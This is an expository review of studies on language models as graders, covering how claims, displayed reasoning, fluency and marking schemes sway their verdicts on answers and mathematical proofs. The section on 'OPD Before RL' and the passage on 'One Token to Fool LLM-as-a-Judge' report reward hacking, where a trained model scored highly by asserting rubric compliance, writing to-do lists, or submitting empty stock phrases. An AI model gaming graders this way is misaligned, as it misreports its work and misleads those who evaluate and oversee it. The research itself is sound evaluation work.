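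When the material included a log listing the failing tests, all nine models caught every defect. The cases are synthetic, and the paper uses them to argue for its own system for settling payments between agents. Still, the comparison suggests that these graders can use evidence when they have it, and that when they have only a claim, they have little to rely on except a general tendency to trust or refuse.

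### Showing graders the reasoning behind an answer

Unlike a bare claim, displayed reasoning contains steps that a grader can test, though graders may not test them. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed ten model graders the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets: single-fact questions (Natural Questions), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500). The answers came from three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1.

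The graders had no reference answer. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first. The researchers classed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong graders and the other seven as weak, based on the models' size and their own accuracy on factual questions.

The table shows how five graders judged Qwen3-8B's answers to the single-fact questions. Only 23.2% of those answers were right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. The table converts these into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers, so the ratio in the last column is the likelihood ratio of the grader's approval.

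| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Ratio, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 2.0 → 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 3.2 → 7.4 |

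Seeing the reasoning made the weak graders accept nearly everything, so their approval, already only slightly informative, became much less so. In 34% of all cases, Qwen3-8B rejected a wrong answer shown alone but accepted it with the reasoning, compared with 0.6% for Claude. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 evidently found errors in the reasoning, and their approval became more informative. But Claude also stopped accepting many right answers. When shown the reasoning, it was "certain" about only 56% of the right answers. Since "uncertain" was the only alternative, some of these rejections may express mild doubt.

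One of the paper's examples shows how the reasoning can mislead. Asked who appears in a Green Day music video, the model first places the song on the wrong album, then settles on the wrong woman and writes "Let me make sure. Yes, sure." The rest of the reasoning is consistent with the first mistake, and it contains no check beyond that claim.

On easy questions, the same behavior can look like an improvement. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the arithmetic questions correctly. When it graded those answers, it gave the right verdict on 75.2% of them without the reasoning and 94.6% with it. Its score rose because it accepted 99% of all answers when it saw the reasoning, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12. Tu and colleagues therefore also tested a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to the competition problems. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the wrong answers without the reasoning and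 59 with it, while GPT-4o accepted one and six. Claude accepted fewer wrong answers with the reasoning, 38 instead of 49, but that is still more than half, so a grader that is selective about facts may not be selective about mathematics.

The strong graders lost their advantage when the reasoning came from a stronger model. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the single-fact answers, showing its reasoning led GPT-4o to accept 87% of wrong answers, up from 17%, and Claude to accept 63%, up from 12%. Without the reasoning, Claude was 7.9 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one; with it, Claude was only 1.2 times as likely. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning is plausible and well structured even when it is wrong. This fits the earlier finding by Zhou, Xu and colleagues that graders miss far more errors in strong models' answers.

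Some of the wrong answers may also be defensible. For a question about when Toyota first came to the United States, the reference answer is 1957, but the model answered 1958. Its reasoning mentions both dates and explains the choice. A grader that accepts this answer may be accepting a different reading of the question. Such cases could explain part of the jump of 50 to 70 points, but not easily all of it.

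Older work on mathematics points to a similar preference for the stronger model's answer. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave graders two worked answers to a problem and asked which were correct. When exactly one was correct, the graders' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if it came from the model with the better overall record, but was often below 20% if it came from the weaker model. Simple stylistic features, such as part-of-speech patterns, predicted 70% to 75% of verdicts. Since style also helps identify the better model, this doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts. But graders that followed the steps would be very unlikely to make so many errors when the weaker model was right.

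### Fluency and factual accuracy

Natural reasoning differs in many ways at once, so Tu and colleagues also edited it. To disrupt its fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. To reduce its factual accuracy, they made one or more of these statements false, for example changing 365 days to 100. They left the answers unchanged. The table gives the share of all answers that each grader accepted when the insertions came at the start of the reasoning. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right.

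| Grader | Original reasoning | Four true, irrelevant statements | One of the four false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the drop came from the interruption. Making the statements false usually lowered acceptance a little further, but acceptance didn't consistently fall as more of them were made false, and GPT-4o accepted more answers when all the statements were false than when only one was. Position also mattered, as the true statements lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate only to 86.0% and GPT-4o's to 39.2% when they came at the end of the reasoning.

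Tu and colleagues conclude that graders use both fluency and factual accuracy as signals. But in the fluency test, GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of answers when 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly all of them. A few irrelevant remarks about astronomy and boiling water make the text look corrupted without making the answer wrong. They might make a careful reader suspicious, but that reader could then check the answer, which these graders had no room to do. Graders that can work through the problem first may be less sensitive, as Zhu, Truong and colleagues found for short mathematics answers.

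Graders that reject answers because something seems wrong will sometimes reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested this with answers that relied on a clause replaced in a newer version of a document. Two model reviewers saw both versions. When any objection to a faulty answer counted as a catch, qwen2.5:14b caught 62% and Gemma 76%. When the reviewer had to object that the clause was no longer in force, the rates were 33% and 24%. The reviewers also objected to a large share of the matching correct answers, which suggests that many of the catches were luck.

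The stricter count is hard to apply, because a human annotator and the scoring program agreed on only 35 of 50 replies. Most disagreements were over whether the reviewer had the wrong clause or only the wrong reason. Even so, a gap of 29 to 52 points is too large to ignore when a grader's catch rate is the only evidence that it checks anything.

### When claims replace the work

The claims described so far accompanied an actual answer, but in *OPD Before RL*, published in October 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues found a model that scored well with responses consisting largely of claims. They trained small models on scientific and technical questions, using rubric scores from Qwen3-32B as the reward, and compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. In one, the small model learned to imitate complete answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the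 score. In the other, the small model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word.

After 600 steps of reward training, the researchers searched the responses for mentions of the rubric and for claims about the response's own correctness, structure or length. The same grader then re-marked the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. Unflagged responses kept their scores.

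| Preparation before reward training | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Learning from next-word probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

For the imitation recipe, the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. The others kept their scores, so the flagged responses must have lost an average of 0.57 points each, out of a possible 1. The new instructions alone lowered the overall score to 0.422. Removing credit where the quoted text was missing or was only a heading lowered it to 0.404.

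One of the questions asked for a derivation in statistical physics: the probabilities of different arrangements of particles that must stay a minimum distance apart, and the partition function $Z$, a sum over all the permitted arrangements. A response from the imitation recipe stated that it presented the count of arrangements, followed by $Z$ and the final distribution, that it was at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria." It scored 1.000. A response from the other recipe wrote out the sum, stated which arrangements it covered and gave the probability of each as

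$$P = \frac{e^{-\beta E}}{Z}$$

where $E$ is the energy of the arrangement and $\beta$ depends on the temperature. It scored 0.648. That may be a fair mark, since writing $Z$ as a restricted sum is still some way from working it out. The serious error is the full marks for the other response. The grader had to decide whether the response contained certain things, and took a statement that it did as sufficient.

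The claims may not account for the whole drop, because a grader that has to quote support for every criterion may be stricter with any response, including an honest one. The researchers also didn't regrade the unflagged responses, so the second recipe's steady score mainly reflects how few of its responses the search flagged. On held-out questions, GPT-4o-mini applied a similar strict procedure to every response, and the two recipes scored much closer together, at 0.815 and 0.829 for a model with 7 billion parameters. How much credit the claims earn therefore seems to depend on the grader, and perhaps on the stage of training. But the physics example and the finding that three quarters of the responses contained such language don't depend on any of these choices.

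Wang and colleagues suspected that the instruction to maximize the score had led the larger model to add claims of compliance to its answers, which the small model then copied. In another run, they dropped that instruction, and the model began to write to-do lists in place of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it listed tasks such as providing a quantitative example and discussing performance, did hardly any of them, and still received 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a search for such lists flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The search can also flag legitimate advice written as instructions, but the drop in score suggests that most of these lists had little content.

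Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, submitted responses that contained no answer, only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. Some general-purpose graders accepted these more than half the time, even though they had the reference answer. Rates varied widely between models and subjects, and several graders rarely made the mistake. For mathematics, removing the question from the grader's prompt sharply reduced the errors. This may be because a grader that sees the question starts to solve it, then approves its own solution instead of comparing the response with the reference.

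To reduce these errors, Zhao and colleagues took the first sentence from each of 20,000 solutions, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the combined set accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Much of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. The same base model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses before any training in grading and 1.1% after training on the ordinary examples alone. Adding the fragments helped most in the worst case, where it cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The phrases used in the empty responses all belong at the beginning of a solution, and the researchers left phrases that announce a completed check to future work.

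### How often a recheck changes the answer

Models that reason at length often do return to their earlier work, so many claims of checking refer to something the model did. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning records from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and marked every place where a model reached an answer. Models often continued past their first answer and reached another, which confirmed the earlier one more than 90% of the time. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2% of cases.

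The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the models' output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

A check should be judged by how many wrong answers remain after it. A high rate of confirmation is not a fault in itself, because a perfect check would confirm every right answer. Suppose a model's first answers are right 70% of the time and rechecking raises this to 73%. Wrong answers have then fallen from 30 in every 100 to 27. A statement that the model rechecked its result would be true, but there would still be 90% as many wrong answers as before, as with the lenient check at the start of this section.

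Checks on intermediate steps show a similar pattern. *Self-Verification Dilemma* found that 85% to 95% of them only confirmed the earlier step. For Qwen3-8B, such rechecks made up 40% to 58% of the steps in which the model reflected on its own reasoning, and the share was larger on easier problems, where errors are presumably rarer. Interrupting rechecks that resembled ones that had rarely found a mistake shortened the output by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy. The method left the more promising rechecks alone, so this result doesn't show that all rechecks are useless.

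Answers with a lot of rechecking may still come from better models, even when the rechecks themselves fix very little. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions with different amounts of rechecking, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the solutions with the most rechecking made the models about 4 points more accurate than training on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3.

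In principle, self-checking can improve accuracy even when the checker is weak. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves this for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, as long as the rates of both kinds of checking error stay within certain bounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement, so it is compatible with the small gains that Kang and colleagues measured.

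Rechecking seems to work much better when it brings in new information. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) examined two models with access to tools for final claims that the evidence didn't support. Gemma made none in 512 cases and Qwen made 33. Qwen corrected all 33 when it then received evidence that ruled them out, but changed none when it received a reply that contained no information. Because this result rests on only 33 claims from one model, the true rate of correction could be as low as 91%.

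## Grading proofs and worked solutions

In the cases so far, an answer had a result that was right or wrong regardless of the surrounding text. A proof has no separate result, because the question already states the conclusion. The argument is the whole answer, so a solution that omits a necessary step is incomplete, however concise it is.

Suppose a question asks for a proof that the average speed over a round trip is never higher than the mean of the two speeds. For speeds $a$ and $b$, the average speed is $2ab/(a+b)$. A short proof starts from $(a-b)^2 \ge 0$, which gives $4ab \le (a+b)^2$. Dividing both sides by $2(a+b)$ then gives

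$$\frac{2ab}{a+b} \le \frac{a+b}{2}$$

A longer answer might work out the case of 30 and 60 km/h (40 against 45) and the case of 20 and 80 km/h (32 against 50), point out the pattern and conclude that the rule always holds. Its numbers and conclusion are correct, but it deserves little credit because two examples can't establish a rule for all speeds. The short proof could also fairly lose a point in a course where students have to derive the formula $2ab/(a+b)$, because it uses the formula without justifying it.

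A grader should check whether each step follows from the premises and earlier steps, and whether the steps together cover every case. This is slow, and there are quicker substitutes. A grader can solve the problem and compare results, match the solution's outline against a known proof, look for the names of the right theorems, or judge whether the text reads like mathematics. These shortcuts fail when a solution resembles a good proof but contains a step that doesn't follow. Proof-checking software checks every step, but it needs proofs written in a formal language.

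### Right answers with invalid reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which graders cannot detect flawed solutions by comparing final answers. They took mathematics problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways, leaving the final answer intact. They removed a premise from the question, so that the solution relied on a fact the question no longer stated; deleted an essential step; shuffled the order of the steps; or had a model write a circular argument that assumed its own conclusion. The graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant it had no flaws. A mark counted as accurate if a flawless solution got a 3 or a flawed one got less.

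For comparison, the graders also marked sound solutions with right answers and unsound solutions with wrong answers. A grader that only solved the problem and compared answers would judge both kinds correctly, but it would accept every damaged solution with a right answer. The first row of the table shows this hypothetical grader.

| | Solving the problems | Grading sound solutions, right answers | Grading unsound solutions, wrong answers | Grading unsound solutions, right answers |
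|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader that only compares results | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Six leading models | 94.7% or more | 91.9% on average | 95.8% on average | 47.9% to 78.6% |
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

GPT 5.4 was the least accurate at grading the damaged solutions with right answers, rating about 52% of them flawless. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, grading 78.6% of them correctly. The 195 people, recruited online in the United States, were only 6 percentage points less accurate at grading these solutions than at solving problems themselves.

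The people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. The last column therefore doesn't compare them on the same problems, but the best model was still more accurate than the people. Comparing the columns with each other is more informative, and shows that people graded the damaged solutions nearly as well as they solved problems, while models that could solve almost all the problems missed between a fifth and a half of the flaws.

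Some of those flaws are debatable. In one shuffled solution, about hours spent watching a television show, the totals came before the sums they depended on. GPT 5.4 recalculated every figure, described the order as "not ideal" and gave full marks. This was an error because such solutions counted as flawed under the grading instructions, but a reader could put the steps back in order and find nothing wrong with them. Missing steps are a more serious fault, and people were also close to chance at detecting them. The models detected most of the circular arguments, which are the closest examples in the dataset to fluent explanations that prove nothing.

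In their written reasoning, many graders first solved the problem, confirmed that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or excused it. They made no such excuses when the final answer was wrong. Because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, Sun and colleagues also took three small open models and replaced the internal activity that a right answer produced with the activity from a wrong one. The models' verdicts flipped. This is good evidence that the right answer itself, and not just the difficulty of spotting the flaw, made these graders lenient.

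### How unsound reasoning reaches a right answer

Sun and colleagues made their flawed solutions deliberately, but models also produce such solutions unprompted. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes how four annotators with training in advanced mathematics went through 680 solutions by a small model whose training had rewarded only right final answers. They sorted the cases of a right answer with unsound reasoning into six types:

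| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing $n = 1, 2, 3$ and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused working, then the correct expression with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
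| Harmless errors | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of $x$ | 15 |

In one example of a miracle step, the model had to find two functions. After two failed attempts, it wrote down the correct functions without deriving them, checked them for $n = 1$ and claimed that they worked for every $n$.

The researchers suspected that the model remembered such answers from its training data. To test this, they made it answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The difference supports their suspicion, but the test is loose, since 64 guesses can include many of the plausible answers when the correct one is a small whole number.

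Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning, but less often. They were tested on 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose these questions because they were prone to this problem, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

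The types of error also vary a lot in severity. A solution might lose one mark in an exam for not checking that $x$ isn't zero, while a miracle step skips the part that the exam was testing. A grader that compares only final answers gives both solutions full marks if their final answers are correct.

A model told to look for these flaws can be strict. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect them and compared its verdicts with the annotators'. It missed 9 of the 304 unsound solutions (3%) but rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones (17%). Sun and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The instructions may explain the difference, as may the fact that the solutions came from small models, whose mistakes are easier to see.

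### Measuring agreement on partial credit

Olympiad graders award from 0 to 7 points, so a comparison of two graders has to take into account how far apart their marks are. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{actual}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{actual}}$ is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks for the same solution. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average that would result from shuffling each grader's marks at random among the solutions. Because the differences are squared, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

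Kappa penalizes some faults that an ordinary correlation does not. Suppose a grader always gives two points more than the expert, and the marks of both have a standard deviation of 2. Their correlation is 1. The average squared disagreement is 4, whereas pairing their marks at random would give $2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 = 12$, so kappa is $1 - 4/12$, or 0.67. A grader that gives every solution 7 points gets a kappa of 0, even if many solutions deserve a 7.

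Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used this measure on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). To write the solutions, they started from a correct proof and its marking scheme, chose a target mark, and planted errors that should reduce the score to that mark. Logical gaps were the most common error, followed by misapplied theorems. Most of each solution still follows the correct proof, so resemblance to a good proof is of little use for telling the solutions apart.

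Two experts who marked the solutions independently reached a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. The researchers then tested 20 model graders, counting versions of a model with and without extended reasoning separately. When given the correct proof and the marking scheme, none reached a kappa of 0.70, which some specialists in automated scoring consider the minimum. The best result was 0.69, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash when the researchers averaged 16 attempts. Without the proof and the scheme, no grader did better than 0.53. Forty-eight solutions are too few to separate graders with similar scores, but the weakest were far behind. GPT-4o's marks were 3.1 points too high on average, and its kappa was 0.06, little better than giving every solution full marks.

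### How a marking scheme can mislead a grader

Several graders in this study did worse with a marking scheme, even though it states what they should look for. The table compares single attempts without help to single attempts with both the scheme and the correct proof. Kendall's tau measures how well two graders agree on the order of the solutions, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

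| Grader | Kappa, without → with | Average points too many or too few, without → with | Kendall's tau, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 → 0.08 | +1.0 → +2.9 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37 → 0.28 | −1.0 → +1.9 | 0.32 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.46 → 0.42 | −0.1 → +1.5 | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 → 0.29 | −0.2 → +1.9 | 0.35 → 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 → 0.56 | −0.6 → +1.0 | 0.35 → 0.52 |

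Ospanov and colleagues examined the first three of these graders closely. One of the USAMO problems is about sharing out cupcakes. Its correct proof builds a graph linking people to groups of cupcakes, then applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition under which everyone can be matched with something acceptable. The experts gave no points to a flawed solution that linked people to single cupcakes instead, an error that invalidates the rest of the proof.

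Without the scheme, GPT-5 Mini called this mistake fatal and gave the solution an average of 0.75 points. With the scheme, it flagged the same mistake and withheld the points for defining the graph, but still gave partial credit for using Hall's theorem, though it noted that this step depended on the faulty graph. The average score rose to 5.6. On a flawed solution to the same problem, Kimi-K2.5's score rose from 0.7 points to the full 7, and it called the faulty graph "a viable reformulation".

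The researchers think the scheme changes the task. A grader without a scheme has to read the proof as a whole and give it one score, so an early mistake lowers the value of everything that depends on it. A scheme divides the proof into items that the grader can judge one at a time. The items name the ingredients of the correct proof, such as Hall's theorem, and a wrong proof that tries the same approach also mentions them. An item worth three points may also lead the grader to award most of them. The scheme therefore has the same weakness as other presence-based criteria, even though all its items sound mathematical.

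This explanation comes from reading the cases with the largest differences, not from an experiment that changed the wording of the scheme. The scheme and proof also seem to make graders more generous in general. In the table, they made GPT-5 more generous by about 1.6 points, and they had the same effect on 13 of the 14 graders that the researchers tested with and without them. GPT-5's grading still improved because it also became much better at ordering the solutions. The three small graders became slightly better at ordering them too, so the scheme and proof seem to have given them some useful information, but the extra generosity outweighed that benefit.

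Stronger models make such errors too. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 5.25 points to a solution of the cupcake problem that deserved none. It penalized the faulty graph but then gave full credit for both later items. Repeating the grading didn't help, because its 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, and a majority vote can't remove an error that recurs nearly every time, as this one did.

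### Arguing for every possible mark

To counter this, Ospanov and colleagues designed a method called MABGrader. It first has the model write a defence of every mark from 0 to 7 for the same solution. The model then acts as a judge and rates how fair one defence is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the program converts to between 0 and 1. Eight of the 16 ratings go to the eight defences in turn. For each of the others, the program picks the mark $g$ with the highest value of

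$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the average rating of that mark's defence so far, $N_g$ is how often the judge has rated it, $t$ is the number of the current round and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours marks with few ratings, so the program spends most of its effort on promising marks without writing off the others too early. This is a standard solution to what mathematicians call the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines.

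Gemini 3 Pro had overrated the cupcake solution. The argument for a 0 was that applying a valid theorem to a broken graph earns no credit, while the argument for a 6 relied on the claim that the student later corrected the mistake. The method chose 0. Over all 48 solutions, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 with majority voting to 0.63 and cut its average excess from 1.4 points to 0.3. Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

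Most of the gain seems to come from writing the defences. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every defence five times and taking the best gave a kappa of 0.56, almost the same as the full method, though it took 40 ratings instead of 16. Some of the improvement may also come from stricter marking, because ties go to the lower mark. Qwen3.5-27B went from giving 1.8 points too many to 1.0 too few. The researchers also chose $c$ on the same 48 solutions, which may make the results look somewhat better than they are.

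### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

An earlier and larger study found that marking schemes helped every grader it tested. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs by three models for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7 using the schemes as guides, but also gave credit for valid approaches that the schemes didn't cover. The table shows how far four model graders' marks were from the experts' on average and, in brackets, how many points too high or too low they were.

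| Grader | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

For all six graders in the study, the marking scheme alone reduced the error more than the reference solution alone did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six give higher marks. Five also became slightly less accurate, though most of these losses are within the margin of error. The marks may rise because a reference solution gives the grader more text for a flawed proof to resemble.

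The marking schemes lowered the scores here but raised them in the study by Ospanov and colleagues, perhaps because the schemes differ. Ma and colleagues print an example that awards points for four steps, lists moves that earn nothing, such as merely stating theorems, and caps the total at 5 if a key lemma is flawed. Such a cap accounts for how a flaw in one step affects the rest of the proof, a connection the small graders failed to make.

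The proofs also differ. Models wrote those in the earlier study without help, and half earned a point or less, so many probably failed in obvious ways. Ospanov and colleagues hid their errors in near-copies of correct proofs. They also tested one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on both kinds, giving it a marking scheme and a reference solution each time. Its kappa was 0.70 on the proofs collected by Ma and colleagues and 0.02 on solutions with planted errors. Kappa also depends on how widely the marks are spread, but a difference this large suggests that the small grader could recognize a poor proof but not an error hidden in a nearly correct one.

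Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, combines the scheme and the reference solution with several independent runs, which lowers the average error slightly, to 0.93 points. They also tested whether a scale of 0 to 7 is more useful than a verdict of right or wrong. For each problem, a grader tried to choose the best of 16 proofs. Experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for the choices of a grader that gave only verdicts and 4.62 for the best possible choices. When all 16 proofs have flaws, marking each one "wrong" gives no reason to prefer any of them, while partial credit can still identify the one that gets furthest.

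### University proofs and questions that are wrong

Unlike most mathematics, competition problems come with correct solutions and tested marking schemes. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) moved to university mathematics, with 272 problems from ten subjects. Five models wrote the proofs, 48 experts marked them on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven model graders marked them again. A mark of 0.9 or more counts as a pass and allows for a small oversight, such as a missing edge case. An isolated error lowers the mark to 0.75.

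The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2%, but only because its errors partly offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and rejected 12.3% of those they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false positive rate, at 38.0%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at 74.8%. GPT-5.2 Pro was about 2.4 times as likely to pass a proof that the experts passed as one they failed. For Llama 4 Maverick the ratio was only 1.3, so its approval was almost uninformative. Some of the false positives are close calls, with scores between 0.75 and 0.9, and the rates don't show how many of the accepted proofs had fatal errors.

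The direction of the errors depended on the subject. In combinatorics, where proofs often have to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, marks from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to proofs that skip routine steps, which experts accept but the models penalize. A short proof that its readers would consider complete can therefore lose points it deserves, although leniency is the more common error.

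The study also found signs that mathematical appearance affects some models' marks. The density of symbols and formulas in a proof correlated with the marks from Qwen 2.5 Max (0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), but hardly at all with those from GPT-5.2 Pro. These correlations are weak and aren't adjusted for the quality of the proofs.

In more clear-cut failures, GPT-5.2 Pro gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several responses that contained only the question and a message that the model had returned no text. It cited the correct problem statement and the formatting. It also gave 0.25 to a coherent proof of an unrelated theorem, and in another case it gave 0.5 even though it explained that the construction didn't do what the problem required. The graders had to give the mark before explaining it, so the explanation couldn't influence the mark. But when graders were allowed to write an analysis first, they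 still passed many proofs in which they had identified substantial flaws.

A few of the questions asked for proofs of false statements, so grading could penalize models for honestly pointing out the error. One question was about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the least total weight. It asked for a proof that a network has only one such tree if and only if two conditions hold, but one of the conditions isn't necessary. Some models showed this with a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as valid but gave 0.75, below the pass mark, because the response hadn't proved what the question asked. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 0.9 and called the insight "superior to the flawed problem statement".

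The reverse happened with a false statement in abstract algebra. Some models "proved" it by inventing properties, such as that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, which is well known to be false. The experts gave these proofs 0, and nearly all the model graders gave them 0.9. A grader that checked each step would have rejected the proof at the invented property, but one that compared the proof with the question would find the required conclusion, reached in the expected style.

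The grading prompt is partly responsible for the penalized objections, since it required graders to use only the rubric, and a rubric for a false statement can hardly reward a refutation. The prompt doesn't justify the other error, because no rubric makes an invented property true. Both are individual cases, so they show that strong graders make such errors but not how often.

Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric that penalizes advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's false positive rate fell only from 38.0% to 34.4%, and the correlation between its marks and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that more detailed instructions do little to improve a grader. But the experts used only the original rubric, so even a grader that followed the stricter one perfectly would have agreed with them less.

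### Leniency in the newest models

Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark last updated on November 19, tests much newer models on handwritten undergraduate work in linear algebra, differential equations and computer science. Each rubric is a list of possible deductions, and the grader decides which ones apply. The grader's score is the average of the share of applicable deductions it makes and the share of inapplicable ones it leaves out. A grader that never deducts anything gets 50%. An earlier version counted only submissions graded without any mistakes, and the same grader got 42% on it because most deductions don't apply to most students.

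Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 91.3%, just ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 90.5%. All of the top ten models were too lenient more often than too strict, so a list of faults evidently doesn't guarantee strict grading. Claude Opus 5.5's rates of missing real errors and of marking correct work as wrong add up to 17.4%. Since the first rate is the larger, it must have missed between 8.7% and 17.4% of the real errors.

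Vals AI also tested how much of this leniency depends on instructions. It had five models grade everything again with one sentence added to the prompt, which told them to deduct whenever an item applied and not to give students the benefit of the doubt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 11 percentage points more of the errors and moved into first place, while Kimi K3 barely changed. Sonnet's improvement fits what Vals AI saw in its linear algebra grading, where Sonnet had detected most of the errors it let through but dismissed them as typos or minor ambiguities. Kimi K3 probably didn't detect the errors it missed, a problem that a firmer instruction can't correct.

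The extra sentence changed scores by up to 4.5 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The scoring also favours strictness. Only about 13% of the possible deductions apply, so each error caught adds about seven times as much to the score as each correct step left unpenalised.

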